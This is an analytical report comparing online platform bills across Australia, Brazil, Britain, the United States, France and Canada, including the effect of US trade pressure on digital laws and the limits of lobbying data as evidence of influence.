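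| Greens | Against | Against |
| Time in Parliament | About ten weeks | Eight days |
| Maximum fine | 5% of global revenue | A$50 million |

The misinformation bill would have let the media regulator monitor platforms and make them keep records about false content. The serious harms it listed included physical injury, vilification of a group, and harm to public health or the operation of government, according to The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill*. Australia's parties regularly disagree about health policy and government, so a law on falsehood in these areas was bound to look partisan. Coalition frontbencher Michaelia Cash said the bill was about "silencing the Australian people", as The Nightly's *Misinformation laws dumped as Albanese Government realises it won’t pass Senate* reported. The Australian Christian Lobby called it "Orwellian", according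 to Christian Daily International's *Australian government withdraws controversial misinformation bill*. The Greens objected instead that the bill exempted traditional media and left platforms to decide what was false.

Labor held only about a third of the Senate, so it needed either the Coalition or the Greens and several independents, and it had neither. ACS's *Government limps away from dangerous disinformation bill* reports Rowland's complaint that the Coalition had promised, while in government, to legislate on misinformation. Her complaint had merit, which suggests that the opposition's objection was partly tactical.

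Public opinion doesn't explain why Australia's age limit passed and its misinformation bill failed. Rowland said 80% of Australians wanted action on misinformation. 36 Months (2024), a group that campaigned for the age limit, cited a YouGov poll in which 77% supported it. Both figures come from advocates and measure different things, but they give no reason to think the age limit was more popular. Brazil's Bill 2630 also stalled, even though most Brazilians favoured regulating platforms.

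Australia's Coalition had called for a social media age limit months before the government introduced one, so the bill effectively had two sponsors. News Corp's newspapers also campaigned for it. The remaining opposition came from the minor parties, independents and some Coalition senators (InnovationAus, *Australia gets world-first social media age ban*). In return for its votes, the Coalition obtained a privacy amendment that requires platforms to offer a reasonable alternative to government-issued identification when they check a user's age (Swinson, Creighton-Selvay and colleagues, 2024, *Social media bill rushed through Parliament*).

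Parliament could move so fast partly because it left for later the hardest question, which was how platforms should keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law tells platforms to take "reasonable steps" and leaves Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, to write guidelines on what those are, according to Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024). Platforms had 12 months to prepare. The Senate committee that examined the bill took public comments for one day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that the law wasn't perfect, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia passes ‘world first’ social media platform age restriction law*.

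The companies also had less leverage against this bill than against laws requiring them to pay for news. Meta could escape Canada's Online News Act by removing news, but a platform that removes users under 16 is doing what this bill requires. The possible fines were also smaller than under the misinformation bill, whose maximum of 5% of revenue would have come to more than US$8 billion for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue of about US$165 billion.

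### Brazil after a viral video

On 6 August 2025 Felipe Bressanim Pereira, a Brazilian YouTuber known as Felca, posted a video called "Adultização" (roughly, "adultification"). He accused influencers of exploiting children for views and showed how a platform's recommendations could lead a new account to sexualised images of minors. The video drew tens of millions of views within days. Two weeks after he posted it, the Chamber of Deputies approved a child-protection bill for online services, and the Senate approved the final text a week later. President Lula signed it in September.

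Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced the bill in 2022, almost three years before the video appeared, and the Senate had already passed a version, so deputies had a developed text when the public began demanding action. Within days of the video's release, Hugo Motta, who had replaced Arthur Lira as Speaker, promised to bring the subject to a vote.

The law covers products and services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. Social media accounts of under-16s must be linked to a guardian's account, and sites with content unsuitable for minors can't rely on users to state their own age. Platforms must remove material that violates children's rights once they receive a valid complaint, without waiting for a court order.

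That last duty resembles the parts of Bill 2630 that opponents had called censorship, and some deputies on the right called it censorship too. The final text made the duty easier for them to accept by exempting journalism and letting only victims, their representatives, prosecutors and child-protection groups make a complaint that triggers removal. The law also forbids regulations that would lead to mass surveillance. Both government and opposition then supported the text. The Chamber approved it without a roll call, so there is no list of how each deputy voted.

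Technology companies objected to the law's wide reach and to content removal without a court order, but the law included both. Video game makers did better at first, when the Chamber loosened a ban on loot boxes (random rewards that players pay for) in games that minors play, but the Senate restored the ban.

The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2025 had also removed most of the companies' protection from liability, so the child-protection law took less from them than Bill 2630 would have in 2023.

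### What Britain dropped

Britain is a closer comparison because a single bill contained both kinds of rule. The Online Safety Bill of 2022 would have made the largest platforms address some content lawful but harmful to adults, such as abuse or the promotion of self-harm. It also contained separate, stricter duties to protect children.

The duties on adults' content divided the governing Conservatives. During the party's leadership contest that summer, candidate Kemi Badenoch called the bill "legislating for hurt feelings". In November 2022 a new minister, Michelle Donelan, removed those duties. Platforms would instead have to enforce their own terms of service and give adults tools to filter what they saw. She kept the children's duties, which require platforms to prevent children from encountering content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

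In September 2022, a coroner found that online content about suicide and self-harm had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. Her father, Ian, became one of the best-known supporters of the UK's Online Safety Bill. In January 2023, almost 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel unless the bill made senior managers criminally liable for some failures to protect children, and the government gave way. Within a few months, pressure from Conservative MPs had weakened the bill's rules on content for adults and tightened those protecting children.

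The bill became law in October 2023, but its aim of protecting children did not settle every dispute. The encrypted messaging services WhatsApp and Signal said they would leave the country rather than scan private messages for images of child abuse. The government kept the power to order scanning but told Parliament that the regulator would use it only when technology could scan messages without breaking encryption.

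### An American bill with 91 votes

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has had more visible support than any other bill discussed here. The US Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, reintroduced it with more than 70 cosponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote in August 2026.

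By then the House had its own version, which passed in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). It passed under a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes. The House version has no duty of care, and Blackburn said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" it.

The two versions differ most over lawful content. The Senate version would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in their design to reduce a defined list of harms, including certain mental health disorders (CT Mirror, 2026). The House version would require reasonable policies against a shorter list: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Much of what the House list covers is already illegal, while a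 post about dieting or depression is usually legal, and whether it harms a teenager depends on what it says and who reads it.

Critics fear that platforms facing lawsuits would remove useful information along with harmful posts. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* cites educational material about being gay and healthy eating as examples. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in 2024 that a duty of care must not "open the door for violations of free speech". Blumenthal replies that the bill regulates design and would not let officials sue over speech. His argument is fair for endless scrolling but harder to defend for recommendations, because the harm depends largely on what the platform recommends.

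A duty of care would expose companies to many negligence suits, so more than speech is at stake. NetChoice, a technology trade group, dislikes both bills but called the House bill a real improvement on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime". Companies that fear lawsuits have a strong reason to use the free-speech argument, though civil liberties groups with no such interest also make it.

The chambers have settled other disputes. House negotiators dropped a provision that would have overridden stricter state laws on children's online safety. They also accepted that a platform should be responsible for what it ought to know about a user's age, not only what it knows. Josh Golin of Fairplay, an advocacy group that supports the Senate bill, said the two sides were closer than they had ever been. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan,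 2026), the White House had meanwhile offered to support KOSA in exchange for blocking some state laws on AI. That offer tied the bill to a separate and equally difficult argument.

KOSA was still not law in mid-November 2026, when its supporters hoped to attach online safety provisions to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

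### The French ban

France's Parliament adopted a ban on social media for under-15s on 21 July 2026. It was due to apply to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from January, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). On 14 August the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck it down.

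Any 60 deputies can refer a new law to the Constitutional Council, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's 2026 post on the decision. Two left-wing groups, La France Insoumise and the Socialists, did so within three days of the vote. About a tenth of the National Assembly's 577 members could therefore obtain a ruling that the majority could not prevent.

The Council accepted that protecting children could justify limiting their access to social media. Its objections, set out in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), were to how the ban worked:

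- It covered nearly every service on which users meet and share content, including hobby forums and social games, whether or not anyone had shown that the service was dangerous.
- It gave parents no way to lift the ban for their own child, and took no account of a child's maturity.
- It would have made adults prove their age too, but Parliament had set no rules on how platforms could check it or how they must protect users' privacy.

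The Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, had already warned in January that a general and absolute ban did not strike a fair balance, and a committee of the upper house, the Sénat, repeated the warning. President Emmanuel Macron responded to the ruling by ordering a legally sounder draft, according to Gulf News' *France’s constitutional authority strikes down social media ban for under-15s*. A new version could meet the first objection by exempting services with good protections, as Canada's Bill C-34 would.

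### Victims, coalitions and speech

Identifiable victims mainly help a bill move sooner. Brazil's child-protection bill had been in Congress for years before one video made it urgent. In the United States, bereaved parents took part in the talks that removed a provision that would have displaced state laws. One of them, Maurine Molak, told The Record that she had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times. But the same parents have not persuaded House leaders to accept a duty of care. Child victims also strengthened the case for Brazil's Bill 2630 after the school attacks of 2023, but it still failed.

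Explaining the votes by pointing to a cross-party coalition is almost circular, so it matters more why parties join one and who is in it. KOSA's coalition includes most of the Senate, but not the House leaders who decide what comes to a vote. A child-safety purpose also doesn't always create a coalition. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, but on the same day it split 15 to 13 along party lines over a bill requiring age checks on pornography sites, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

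Which parties support a bill probably depends most on how much lawful speech it could restrict. Under the same government and Parliament, Britain's bill kept its child-safety duties but lost those concerning adults' lawful content. In Australia, the Coalition opposed a bill on false statements but voted for one on age limits. KOSA is a child-safety bill, but it has stalled over the provision most likely to affect lawful posts. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps was also easier to support because it targets a product few politicians would defend.

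However, these objections are narrower only in whose speech they concern. An age limit takes away every account a 14-year-old has, whereas the Australian misinformation bill would have let adults keep their accounts and affected only some of their posts. Adults would object loudly to losing all their accounts, but under-16s can't vote and many of their parents want the limit, so an age limit is easier to pass even though it is no smaller a restriction. The French Council took the restriction on children seriously, although most of Parliament had not.

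The sample is also small, and child-safety provisions have not always been enough to get a bill passed. The duties to protect children in Canada's Bill C-63 died along with its rules on hate speech.

### Does Australia's age limit work?

The evidence so far is mixed. Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks after Australia's age limit took effect in December 2025, according to the eSafety Commissioner, but studies that OpenMedia cited to Canadian MPs found that most under-16s were still on social media. Both can be true because Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so the 4.7 million must include unused accounts and many children with several accounts. Some children will also have opened new accounts with a false age or an older relative's help.

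Neither finding shows whether children are better off. The law was meant to reduce harms such as bullying, lost sleep and exposure to disturbing content, but a child who moves to a smaller, less supervised service could be worse off even though the platforms' numbers improve. The law bars only accounts, so under-16s can still watch videos on some services without logging in. They then lose the parental controls and content settings of a supervised account.

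As in the Canadian debate over C-34, the loss of privacy falls largely on people the law does not aim to restrict. Under the Coalition's amendment, adults needn't show a passport, but the other ways of checking age also use personal data. KOSA's critics make a related argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told the Senate that limiting the data companies collect, from everyone or at least from children, would address some of the causes of harm.

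An age limit can also cut off children who rely on online communities because they are isolated at home or school, such as some gay teenagers. Supporters reply that a limit makes it easier for parents to refuse their child an account, because fewer of the child's friends have one. That benefit depends on most children complying, and the available studies suggest that hasn't happened. The Digital Duty of Care Act of November 2026 may therefore matter more to many young Australians than the age limit, since it applies to the services they still use.

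## Can trade pressure from the United States undo a platform law?

Trade pressure has undone at least one digital law. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would scrap its digital services tax, two days after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. The effect is less clear elsewhere. Brazil kept its platform rules despite tariffs, South Korea had domestic reasons to delay its competition bill, and Australia passed its news levy in August 2026 after the White House called it extortion.

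### How the pressure works

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The American importer pays it, but foreign exporters lose sales or have to cut their prices. A tariff imposed in response to a platform law therefore mostly hurts farmers and manufacturers who have nothing to do with the internet, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government against the law.

Trump imposed his largest tariffs under an emergency powers law that let him act almost overnight, but the Supreme Court struck them down. According to Agri-Pulse, he then set a temporary 10% global tariff, which his officials planned to replace in July 2026 using Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs and other sanctions against foreign practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Office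 of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates the practice and decides for itself whether it qualifies.

France's digital services tax was an early test. Such a tax applies to the revenue a large online company earns from a country's users, even if the company has no office there. USTR opened a case on the French tax in July 2019, held a hearing in August, published its findings in December and held another hearing in January on how to respond (USTR, *Section 301*). In 2020 it opened cases on ten more governments' taxes, including those of Brazil, the EU and the United Kingdom (Crowell & Moring, *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*). According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, USTR eventually suspended its retaliation while governments negotiated over international tax rules.

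USTR has to investigate before it can impose a tariff under Section 301, which makes some threats less believable. In June 2026 Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that introduced a digital services tax, and said it would override existing trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Section 301 can't produce an immediate tariff, so a government could reasonably doubt the timing, but not that some tariff might follow.

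US officials can also offer lower tariffs in trade talks in return for a promise about digital rules. These demands are the hardest to trace because governments rarely publish what each side asked for.

### How companies ask for it

In a submission to USTR's review of foreign trade barriers, the trade association CCIA called Australia's proposed levy a "coercive and discriminatory tax", according to ChannelNews' *Trump's Trade War's Next Target Could Be Australia's Media Laws*. USTR named the levy in its 2026 report on trade barriers and said the United States was monitoring it. When the Australian government published a draft of the levy that April, CCIA asked for "targeted trade remedies" if it passed, according to Gray (2026) in *Australia waits on retaliation from the US over the News Bargaining Incentive*.

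After the levy passed, CCIA urged Australia to repeal it and American policymakers to prepare a response. Its main legal argument rests on the two countries' free trade agreement, which forbids either government from making an advantage conditional on domestic content. The argument has some basis because a platform can reduce its levy only by paying Australian news businesses, but whether those payments count as "domestic content" is open to dispute. *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta made a similar complaint in June and warned of a US trade response. This threat was more useful to Meta than threatening to withdraw news, because withdrawing news would not have reduced the levy and any tariff would fall on Australian exporters.

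It is harder to show that such requests change what US officials do. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (June 2026) set out grounds for investigating the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. On 21 July, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress also wanted trade investigations. Trump announced one three days later. But the EU had fined Google €890 million the day before his announcement, and the fine could have prompted it without any lobbying. USTR had also threatened European companies such as Siemens and Spotify with fees or restrictions after the EU fined X in December 2025.

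American officials made similar complaints before Trump's second term. USTR asked Australia to reconsider its original bargaining code in January 2021, and Nieman Lab (2021) noted that the office had defended American technology companies abroad under both parties.

### Canada drops a tax

Canada's digital services tax was 3% of the revenue above C$20 million a year that large companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump ended all trade talks with Canada, citing the tax. Two days later Prime Minister Mark Carney's government said it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

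Trade pressure is the only convincing explanation for why Canada dropped the tax. The government had insisted earlier that month that the tax would go ahead, and it said it was dropping the tax to help the negotiations. Gao and Krever (2025) wrote at the start of that June that New Zealand and India had already given up similar taxes, while other countries were standing firm.

Canada gained very little from the concession. Trump raised tariffs on some Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August and broke off talks again in October, this time over an advertisement by the province of Ontario. In September 2026, Semafor's *House Republicans vent tariff frustrations* (2026) still described a trade war between the two countries.

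Canada's retreat on streaming is a less clear example of trade pressure. In June 2026 the government moved to block new rules that would have made streaming services help fund Canadian content, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). American officials had complained about the law behind these rules, and the North American trade agreement was due for review on 1 July, so trade probably influenced the decision. But the government also had a domestic reason to hesitate, because streaming companies might have passed the cost on to subscribers. Some of these companies were already challenging earlier payments in court.

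In the same two weeks, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would bind some of the biggest American technology companies, so it evidently didn't think it had to give up every digital law the US government might dislike. The Online News Act seems more negotiable, since the government has reportedly held talks with Meta about an exemption.

### Brazil keeps its rules

In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. His letter to President Lula complained about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and about Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. A few days later the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation, corruption and other subjects.

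Brazil's Supreme Court widened platforms' liability less than three weeks before USTR opened its Section 301 case. The ruling stayed in place, and in September Lula signed the child-protection law. *Markets assess potential impacts of US Section 301 tariffs on Brazil* (Tinti, Laporta and colleagues, 2026) reports that USTR finished the case in June 2026 and proposed a 25% tariff. USTR exempted more goods before the tariff was due to start in July, Law360's *USTR Broadens Exemptions Ahead Of 25% Brazil Tariff* reports.

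Lula had little to gain by giving in on platform regulation. The American complaints covered so many subjects that changing one law might not have reduced the tariff, and no Brazilian president could order the Supreme Court to reverse its ruling or drop the case against Bolsonaro. The tariff also let Lula present himself as defending the country against a foreign government.

In an interview with Tate in *How American Big Tech guards the profits it extracts around the world*, Agência Pública co-founder Natalia Viana said that Trump's alliance with technology companies was "really scaring off a lot of other governments". But in the same answer she cited Brazil's child-protection law as evidence that regulation was still advancing. Governments may have dropped plans they never made public, so a list of known bills probably understates the effect she describes.

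### South Korea delays a bill

South Korea's competition regulator proposed a platform law in December 2023. It would have identified dominant platforms in advance and barred them from practices such as favouring their own products. Two months later, the regulator withdrew the plan for more work after American business groups objected, as did Korean internet companies and start-ups. That was almost a year before Trump returned to office, so his tariffs can't explain the first delay.

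US trade pressure probably does explain the second delay. Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025 after promising to regulate platforms, but his party put the bill off that summer while his government negotiated over tariffs. In the trade deal that followed, South Korea promised that US companies would not face discrimination in digital services policy, according to ITIF. The promise doesn't forbid a platform law, and one that applied equally to Google and to Naver, the largest Korean search company, might comply. But the government would now have to consider how the US Trade Representative would interpret the law, and the Korean companies that opposed the bill have gained a useful argument against it.

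### Australia passes its levy anyway

The Australian government announced its levy in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. Officials in both countries soon warned that it could bring tariffs on Australia's A$33 billion of exports to the United States, according to the US Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. Capital Brief reported that the government put the plan on hold until after Australia's 2025 election. Information Age linked the slow progress that followed to fear of retaliation.

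Trade pressure probably explains some of the delay, but not all of it, because the government also had to redesign the levy and fight an election. According to UTS (2025), the Treasurer was in Washington in February 2025 to discuss possible tariffs on steel and aluminium. That would have been an awkward time to publish a bill charging American companies.

The threats became more explicit once the draft appeared in April 2026. A White House spokesman promised to defend American companies from digital services taxes and "other forms of foreign extortion", and Gray reported that Trump was expected to order USTR to propose retaliation. In June, Trump responded to European plans by threatening a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax. Australia doesn't call its levy a digital services tax, but a tax specialist, in an article reprinted in Switzer's *Why some US Republicans want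 to punish Australia*, argues that it has some of the same economic effects because it takes a share of revenue from a few large, mostly American companies.

The US government did impose tariffs on Australia, but they had little visible connection to the levy. In July it imposed them on about 60 trading partners for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to Reuters' *Australia to raise concerns over new tariffs with Trump, PM Albanese says* (2026). It had proposed a rate of 12.5% for Australia. John Kunkel of the US Studies Centre thought the forced-labour investigation was probably an attempt to give American tariffs a firmer legal basis. If he is right, Australia would have faced the tariff with or without the levy.

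Parliament passed the levy less than a month later. As of early December 2026, the United States does not seem to have retaliated over the levy. USTR (2026) announced findings in 14 more Section 301 cases in November, but they concerned excess manufacturing capacity. Retaliation remains a risk because some Republicans have called for it and the platforms have not yet had to pay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made it hard for himself to drop the levy. After a USTR report criticised it in 2025, he said that payment for news was "not up for negotiation", according to Capital Brief's *Albanese says Australia will not negotiate with US on news bargaining code*. The opposition and the largest publishers also supported the levy. Australia could instead offer the United States rare earths, which it wanted in case China cut off supplies. Hayley Channer of the US Studies Centre described them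 as arguably Australia's best bargaining chip.

American complaints may even have widened the law. Google had objected that the draft arbitrarily left out Microsoft and others, and the final version covers Microsoft's LinkedIn. The government hardly retreated by narrowing the levy to advertising revenue, because it also raised the rate.

### Why Canada yielded and Australia did not

The amounts at stake don't explain the difference. Canada's budget officer had estimated that the digital services tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, and the Australian government expected about A$250 million a year from its draft levy. The table compares these sums with each country's exports to the United States, assuming that exports stay the same and that exporters bear the whole cost of a tariff.

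| | Canada's digital services tax | Australia's news levy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value | C$1.4 billion | A$250 million |
| Yearly exports to the US | About C$600 billion | A$33 billion |
| Tariff increase that would cost as much | 0.24 percentage points | 0.76 percentage points |

In practice, exporters would bear only part of a tariff's cost, so the true break-even points are higher, though still small. Either government would have saved money by giving up its measure if doing so had reliably prevented even a modest tariff, but the likelihood of preventing one differed between the two.

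Canada could restart trade talks in June 2025 by dropping its tax, because Trump had tied the talks to it. Australia had no comparable offer in August 2026. The official reason for the tariffs it wanted removed was forced labour, and the United States already sold more to Australia than it bought. When a senator raised that surplus, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the 10% tariff then in force and said America "should be running up the score on Australia", according to Capital Brief's *US trade advisor doubles down on Australia tariffs*. Albanese could also see that Canada had dropped its tax and still ended up in a trade war.

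Dependence on the American market matters too. In 2024 the United States bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, a little under a fifth of South Korea's, an eighth of Brazil's and a twentieth of Australia's. Canada and South Korea, the two most dependent countries, also conceded the most, though four countries are too few to prove much.

Taxes look more vulnerable to American pressure than safety rules. Canada dropped a tax but pressed on with C-34, and Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care Act three months after the levy. A tax is an easier target for USTR because its cost can be measured and few companies pay it, and USTR has brought cases against such taxes since 2019. A government can also repeal a tax without seeming to abandon children. But Britain kept its digital services tax when it signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and the Australian levy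 also survived. Safety rules draw American pressure too. The EU's December 2025 fine on X for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act was followed by a threat of retaliation.

### Pressure over foreign AI rules

The evidence on AI is much thinner, and most of it concerns diplomacy rather than tariffs. UTS (2025) cites two news reports from early 2025. One said the Trump administration was pushing the EU to delay its AI rules, and the other said British ministers had delayed plans to regulate AI as they sought to align with that administration. The EU did later postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, but European companies and governments had wanted a delay for their own reasons.

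As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of the United States imposing a tariff or opening a Section 301 investigation specifically because of a foreign AI law. This is weak evidence of restraint, because few such laws yet cost American developers much, and a demand made privately in trade talks might never become public.

The same trade measures could affect AI laws even in a case that doesn't mention AI. Canada's C-34 and Australia's duty of care both cover chatbots, so a trade complaint against either would also be a complaint about AI rules. South Korea's promise on "digital services policy" might also cover AI services. A foreign law that covers only the most capable models would apply mostly to American companies, and CCIA has already objected to Australia's levy on similar grounds.

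## What separates the bills that passed from those that failed?

Each platform bill that failed would have restricted what adults could lawfully say, or looked to many legislators as if it would, and none had secured the votes it needed. Lobbying does not distinguish these bills from the ones that passed, because technology companies fought several of the successful bills just as hard.

### Twelve bills side by side

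The table compares twelve bills on seven factors:

- Industry opposition is "strong" if companies campaigned publicly against the bill, or threatened to withdraw a service or seek trade retaliation. "Some" covers anything quieter.
- A business ally is a domestic company or industry that stood to receive money.
- Victims are a "yes" if particular people's cases drove the debate, and "some" if supporters relied on victims more generally.
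- The speech column records new speech crimes and rules likely to restrict adults' lawful posts. "Limited" means that the rules mainly concern children, illegal content or a service's design.
- A majority is secure if the government had one, or if another party had agreed to support the bill before the final vote.
- The time column refers to the last serious attempt to pass the bill.
- An easy escape is a cheap way for a company to avoid the main duty.

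| Bill | Outcome | Industry opposition | Business ally | Victims | Speech rules | Secure majority | Time left | Easy escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bill 2630 | Shelved | Strong | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil, child protection | Passed | Some | No | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada, Online News Act | Passed | Strong | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
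| Canada, C-63 | Died | Some | No | Some | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canada, C-34 | Pending | Some | No | Some | Limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, bargaining code | Passed | Strong | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, misinformation | Withdrawn | Some | No | No | Yes | No | Little | No |
| Australia, age limit | Passed | Some | No | Some | No | Yes | Little | No |
| Australia, news levy | Passed | Strong | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
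| Australia, duty of care | Passed | Some | No | Some | Limited | By deal | Yes | No |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Passed | Strong | No | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States, KOSA (2024) | Expired | Strong | No | Yes | Disputed | Senate only | Little | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. KOSA's sponsors deny that it regulates speech, and C-63 seemed to have plenty of time when the government introduced it. The table lists no business ally for Australia's age limit because News Corp, which campaigned for it, stood to receive no payment under it. The table omits the French ban on social media for under-15s because Parliament passed it but a court stopped it.

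All four bills that failed have a "yes" or "disputed" in the speech column, and none of the seven that passed do. Six of the seven that passed had a secure majority, while none of the failures did. Three of the four failures were short of time, compared with one of the seven successes. Strong industry opposition was about as common in both groups, facing four of the bills that passed and two of those that failed. Business allies and victims also appear in both groups.

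The perfect split on speech is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone filling in such a table knows how each bill ended, and will more readily find a speech problem in a bill that failed because of one. The speech and majority columns also partly record the same cause, since Australia's misinformation bill lacked a majority largely because of its likely effects on speech. Britain is a better test, because ministers removed the duties on adults' lawful content and the rest of the bill then passed. But the governing party had a majority throughout, so the original text might have passed too.

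### Why lobbying can't explain the difference

SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* argues that technology companies use the same tactics from Brazil to India, and that the tactics work. The more uniform the tactics are, however, the less they can explain why some bills pass and others fail, even if no bill would fail without them.

A better approach is to compare two bills that are as alike as possible, except that one passed and the other failed. The features they share can't be enough to explain the different outcomes, so the explanation must involve some other difference between them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference.

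The same Canadian Parliament considered the Online News Act and C-63, under the same Liberal minority government. Google and Meta threatened to remove news over the Online News Act, but it became law 14 months after its introduction. C-63 provoked no comparable campaign and never reached a vote in principle. Neither the strength of lobbying nor the lack of a majority can therefore explain the outcomes by itself. The remaining differences are that publishers wanted the Online News Act, that C-63 contained hate-speech offences, and that the government introduced the Online News Act much earlier in that Parliament. Comparing the two bills can't show which of these differences mattered most.

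Brazil's two bills are less closely matched. Lula was president during the decisive debates on both, and many of the same companies lobbied against both. But the child-protection bill had narrower rules on speech, did not make platforms pay for news, and was debated under a different Speaker. It also had support from the opposition and was helped by a viral video. The lobbying differed somewhat too, because the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling had left the companies with less to defend.

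Lobbying can still matter when a bill has only a thin majority, and Google's campaign probably helped to stop Bill 2630 for that reason. A similar campaign against Australia's bargaining code, which both main parties supported, won amendments but did not stop the law.

### What the lobbying database can show

Agência Pública and CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, worked with 15 other newsrooms to record this lobbying across borders. According to Agência Pública's *How Big Tech's "Invisible Hand" Reaches Latin American Regulators*, they documented 2,977 "influence actions" involving 2,508 public officials. The records cover ten countries and the EU, and most date from 2019 to June 2025. The newsrooms also collected 801 bills and 315 court cases.

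The reporters used more than 180 public sources. Chile has an official lobbying register and Brazil publishes officials' agendas. Where no register existed, reporters filed freedom of information requests and searched building entry logs, social media and old news stories. They defined an influence action broadly, to include meetings, requests for meetings, gifts, training sessions, company statements on bills and the hiring of former officials. They then used AI to sort the records by topic and checked the results by hand.

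The database is most useful for showing how companies work through intermediaries. ALAI, a trade association founded by Google, Facebook and three other companies, published three papers against Bill 2630 in the spring of 2023. Its lobbyist for the Andean countries logged 22 visits to members of Colombia's Congress between October 2023 and December 2024, and also met Ecuador's data protection chief. ALAI's results varied much more than its methods. In Colombia it belonged to a coalition that persuaded Congress to amend a rule on content harmful to children's mental health. In Brazil it argued for keeping Article 19, which protected platforms from liability, and lost in the Supreme Court. ALAI says it represents the whole sector and deals with governments through the usual formal channels.

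The totals are much less useful for comparing countries. A country with a strict register will look more heavily lobbied than one that keeps no records. About 42% of the actions (1,245) have no clear topic, and most of these seem to be the 904 visits by lobbyists to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies whose purpose the reporters could not verify. The project also found at least 59 people who had moved between government and the industry. At least 54 of them appear to be Brazilian cases, probably because reporters searched so thoroughly in Brazil. Agência Pública warns that the figures aren't directly comparable between countries, and its methodological note lists officials from 17 countries, not ten.

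The newsrooms have a stake in the subject too, which they disclosed. CLIP published a list showing that Agência Pública had received about US$350,000 from Google and Facebook programmes since 2020. The parent company of Crikey, the Australian partner, still receives money from Google under the bargaining code. This could bias the newsrooms either way, because they have depended on the companies' money but would also gain from laws that force the companies to pay.

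#### Why contacts don't measure influence

Even a complete count of contacts would not measure influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains that officials may anticipate what a powerful group wants and avoid proposing anything it would fight, which gives the group great influence and little reason to lobby. Other groups lobby hard to satisfy their members. A company that seems to have lost may also have prevented a worse outcome.

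Heavy lobbying can be a response to regulation as well as an obstacle to it. Agência Pública's *Big Tech's Invisible Hand* reports that technology companies spent €67 million on lobbying in the EU in 2024, 57% more than in 2020. Over that period, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, one of the strictest platform laws in the world. The companies probably spent more partly because there was more regulation to oppose.

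Dür describes three better ways to look for influence: tracing a decision step by step, asking participants and observers who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each side wanted. Accounts of Bill 2630 rely mostly on the first two. Dür points out that both share a weakness, because people have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own role.

Comparing what a company wanted with what it got gives different answers depending on the starting point. Suppose Google wanted to pay Canadian publishers nothing. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimate implied a payment of about C$219 million a year, and Google ended up paying C$100 million, so it got 54% of what it wanted. The government's modelling implied at most C$110 million, and measured from there, Google got 9%. The method can also credit companies for luck. C-63 died, as a company opposed to it would have wished, but mainly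 because it was a combined bill, the House was blocked and Parliament was prorogued.

### Does business win when few people are watching?

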